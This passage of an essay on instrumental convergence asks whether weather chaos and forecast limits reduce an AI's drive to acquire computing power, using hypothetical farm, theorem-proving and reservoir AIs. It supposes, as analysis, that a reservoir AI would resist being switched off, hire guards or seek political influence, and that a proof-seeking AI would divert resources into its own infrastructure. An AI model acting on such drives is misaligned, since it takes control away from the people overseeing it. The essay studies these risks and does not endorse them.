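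Competition between AIs is a better reason for demand for computing power to keep growing. An AI that revises its plans every hour may lose to one that revises them every minute, which would give both a reason to become faster. Each needs only to notice and exploit changes before the other does, which doesn't require predicting the distant future. But speed helps only if there is something new to react to, and an AI might do better by making a deal with its rival. Bostrom warns that uncertainty about other powerful agents complicates his argument in ways that nobody fully understands.

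Chaos seems most likely to increase the demand for computing power when an AI has many decisions to make, each depends on fairly exact odds, and delays are harmful. An AI that balances supply and demand for an electricity company every few minutes meets these conditions, while one making a single decision with an obvious safe option does not.

### What three different agents would buy next

Whether a forecast limit weakens an AI's motive to acquire computing power depends on its goal, as three hypothetical cases illustrate. The first AI manages a farm and must decide today what to plant, although the farm's profit depends on next month's weather. The second looks for mathematical proofs. The third must keep a country's reservoirs between two fixed levels for 300 years.

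The farm AI can plant a thirsty crop, which earns 10 units in a wet month and 2 in a dry one, or a hardy crop, which earns 6 in either. Wet and dry months are equally likely, so both crops earn an average of 6. A perfect forecast would raise the average to 8, because the AI would plant the thirsty crop only before wet months. But suppose the best possible forecast a month ahead can only shift the odds to 60–40 in either direction. When it favours a wet month, the AI plants the thirsty crop and earns an average of 6.8. When it favours a dry month, the AI plants the hardy crop and earns 6, so its overall average is 6.4.

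If irrigation costs 3 units and makes the thirsty crop earn 10 in any weather, the AI makes a profit of 7 without a forecast, so it should buy irrigation next. After that, even a perfect forecast is worth nothing to this farm, because the AI will plant the thirsty crop anyway. If irrigation were impossible, the AI would pay for the computing behind the 60–40 forecast, then turn to insurance or a mixture of crops. Chaos weakens the motive to acquire computing power most in this case, but the AI might still use spare computers to breed better crops if its goal were to earn as much as possible.

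The AI looking for proofs would probably buy computers next, along with the electricity to run them. It starts from axioms that it knows exactly, so chaos would not limit its work, and no predictability horizon would end the gains from more computing power. Those gains might still diminish. If each new theorem took ten times as much computing as the one before, the number of proofs would grow only with the logarithm of computing power. At some point, better algorithms might be a better purchase than more machines, as Omohundro's principle would suggest.

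For an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, the wording of its goal matters more than any forecast limit. *Superintelligence 12* lists a "Riemann hypothesis catastrophe" among Bostrom's examples of an AI that diverts most of the available resources into its own infrastructure. An AI that wanted only one proof could stop after finding it, apart from any further checking, but one that wanted as many proofs as possible would always have another to look for.

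The reservoir AI cannot forecast the weather for 300 years, but it only needs to measure the water, open gates before a storm and pump water in during a drought. Forecasts a few days ahead would help it lower the reservoirs in time, so it might buy some computing power to make them. After that, larger spillways, spare pumps and extra water in storage would probably help more than further computing power.

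Rare disasters are the main problem for an AI that runs a dam. For the dam to have a 99% chance of lasting 300 years without failing, its chance of failure must stay below about 1 in 30,000 each year. No country has flood records long enough to show what a 1-in-30,000-year flood looks like. The AI could simulate the climate instead, but it would need about 100 such floods to estimate their frequency to within about 10%, which means simulating about 3 million years. It would need this large amount of computing only because the weather is unpredictable. The need is limited, though, because at some point a bigger spillway costs less than a better estimate of the flood, especially when the climate model itself may be wrong.

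Over three centuries, people would probably be a greater threat to the reservoirs than any flood. A government might cut the maintenance budget, drain a reservoir to build houses or switch the AI off. An AI that cared only about the water levels would have a reason to prevent all of these, and better weather forecasts would not remove that reason. After buying pumps and spillways, it might pay for guards or seek political influence.
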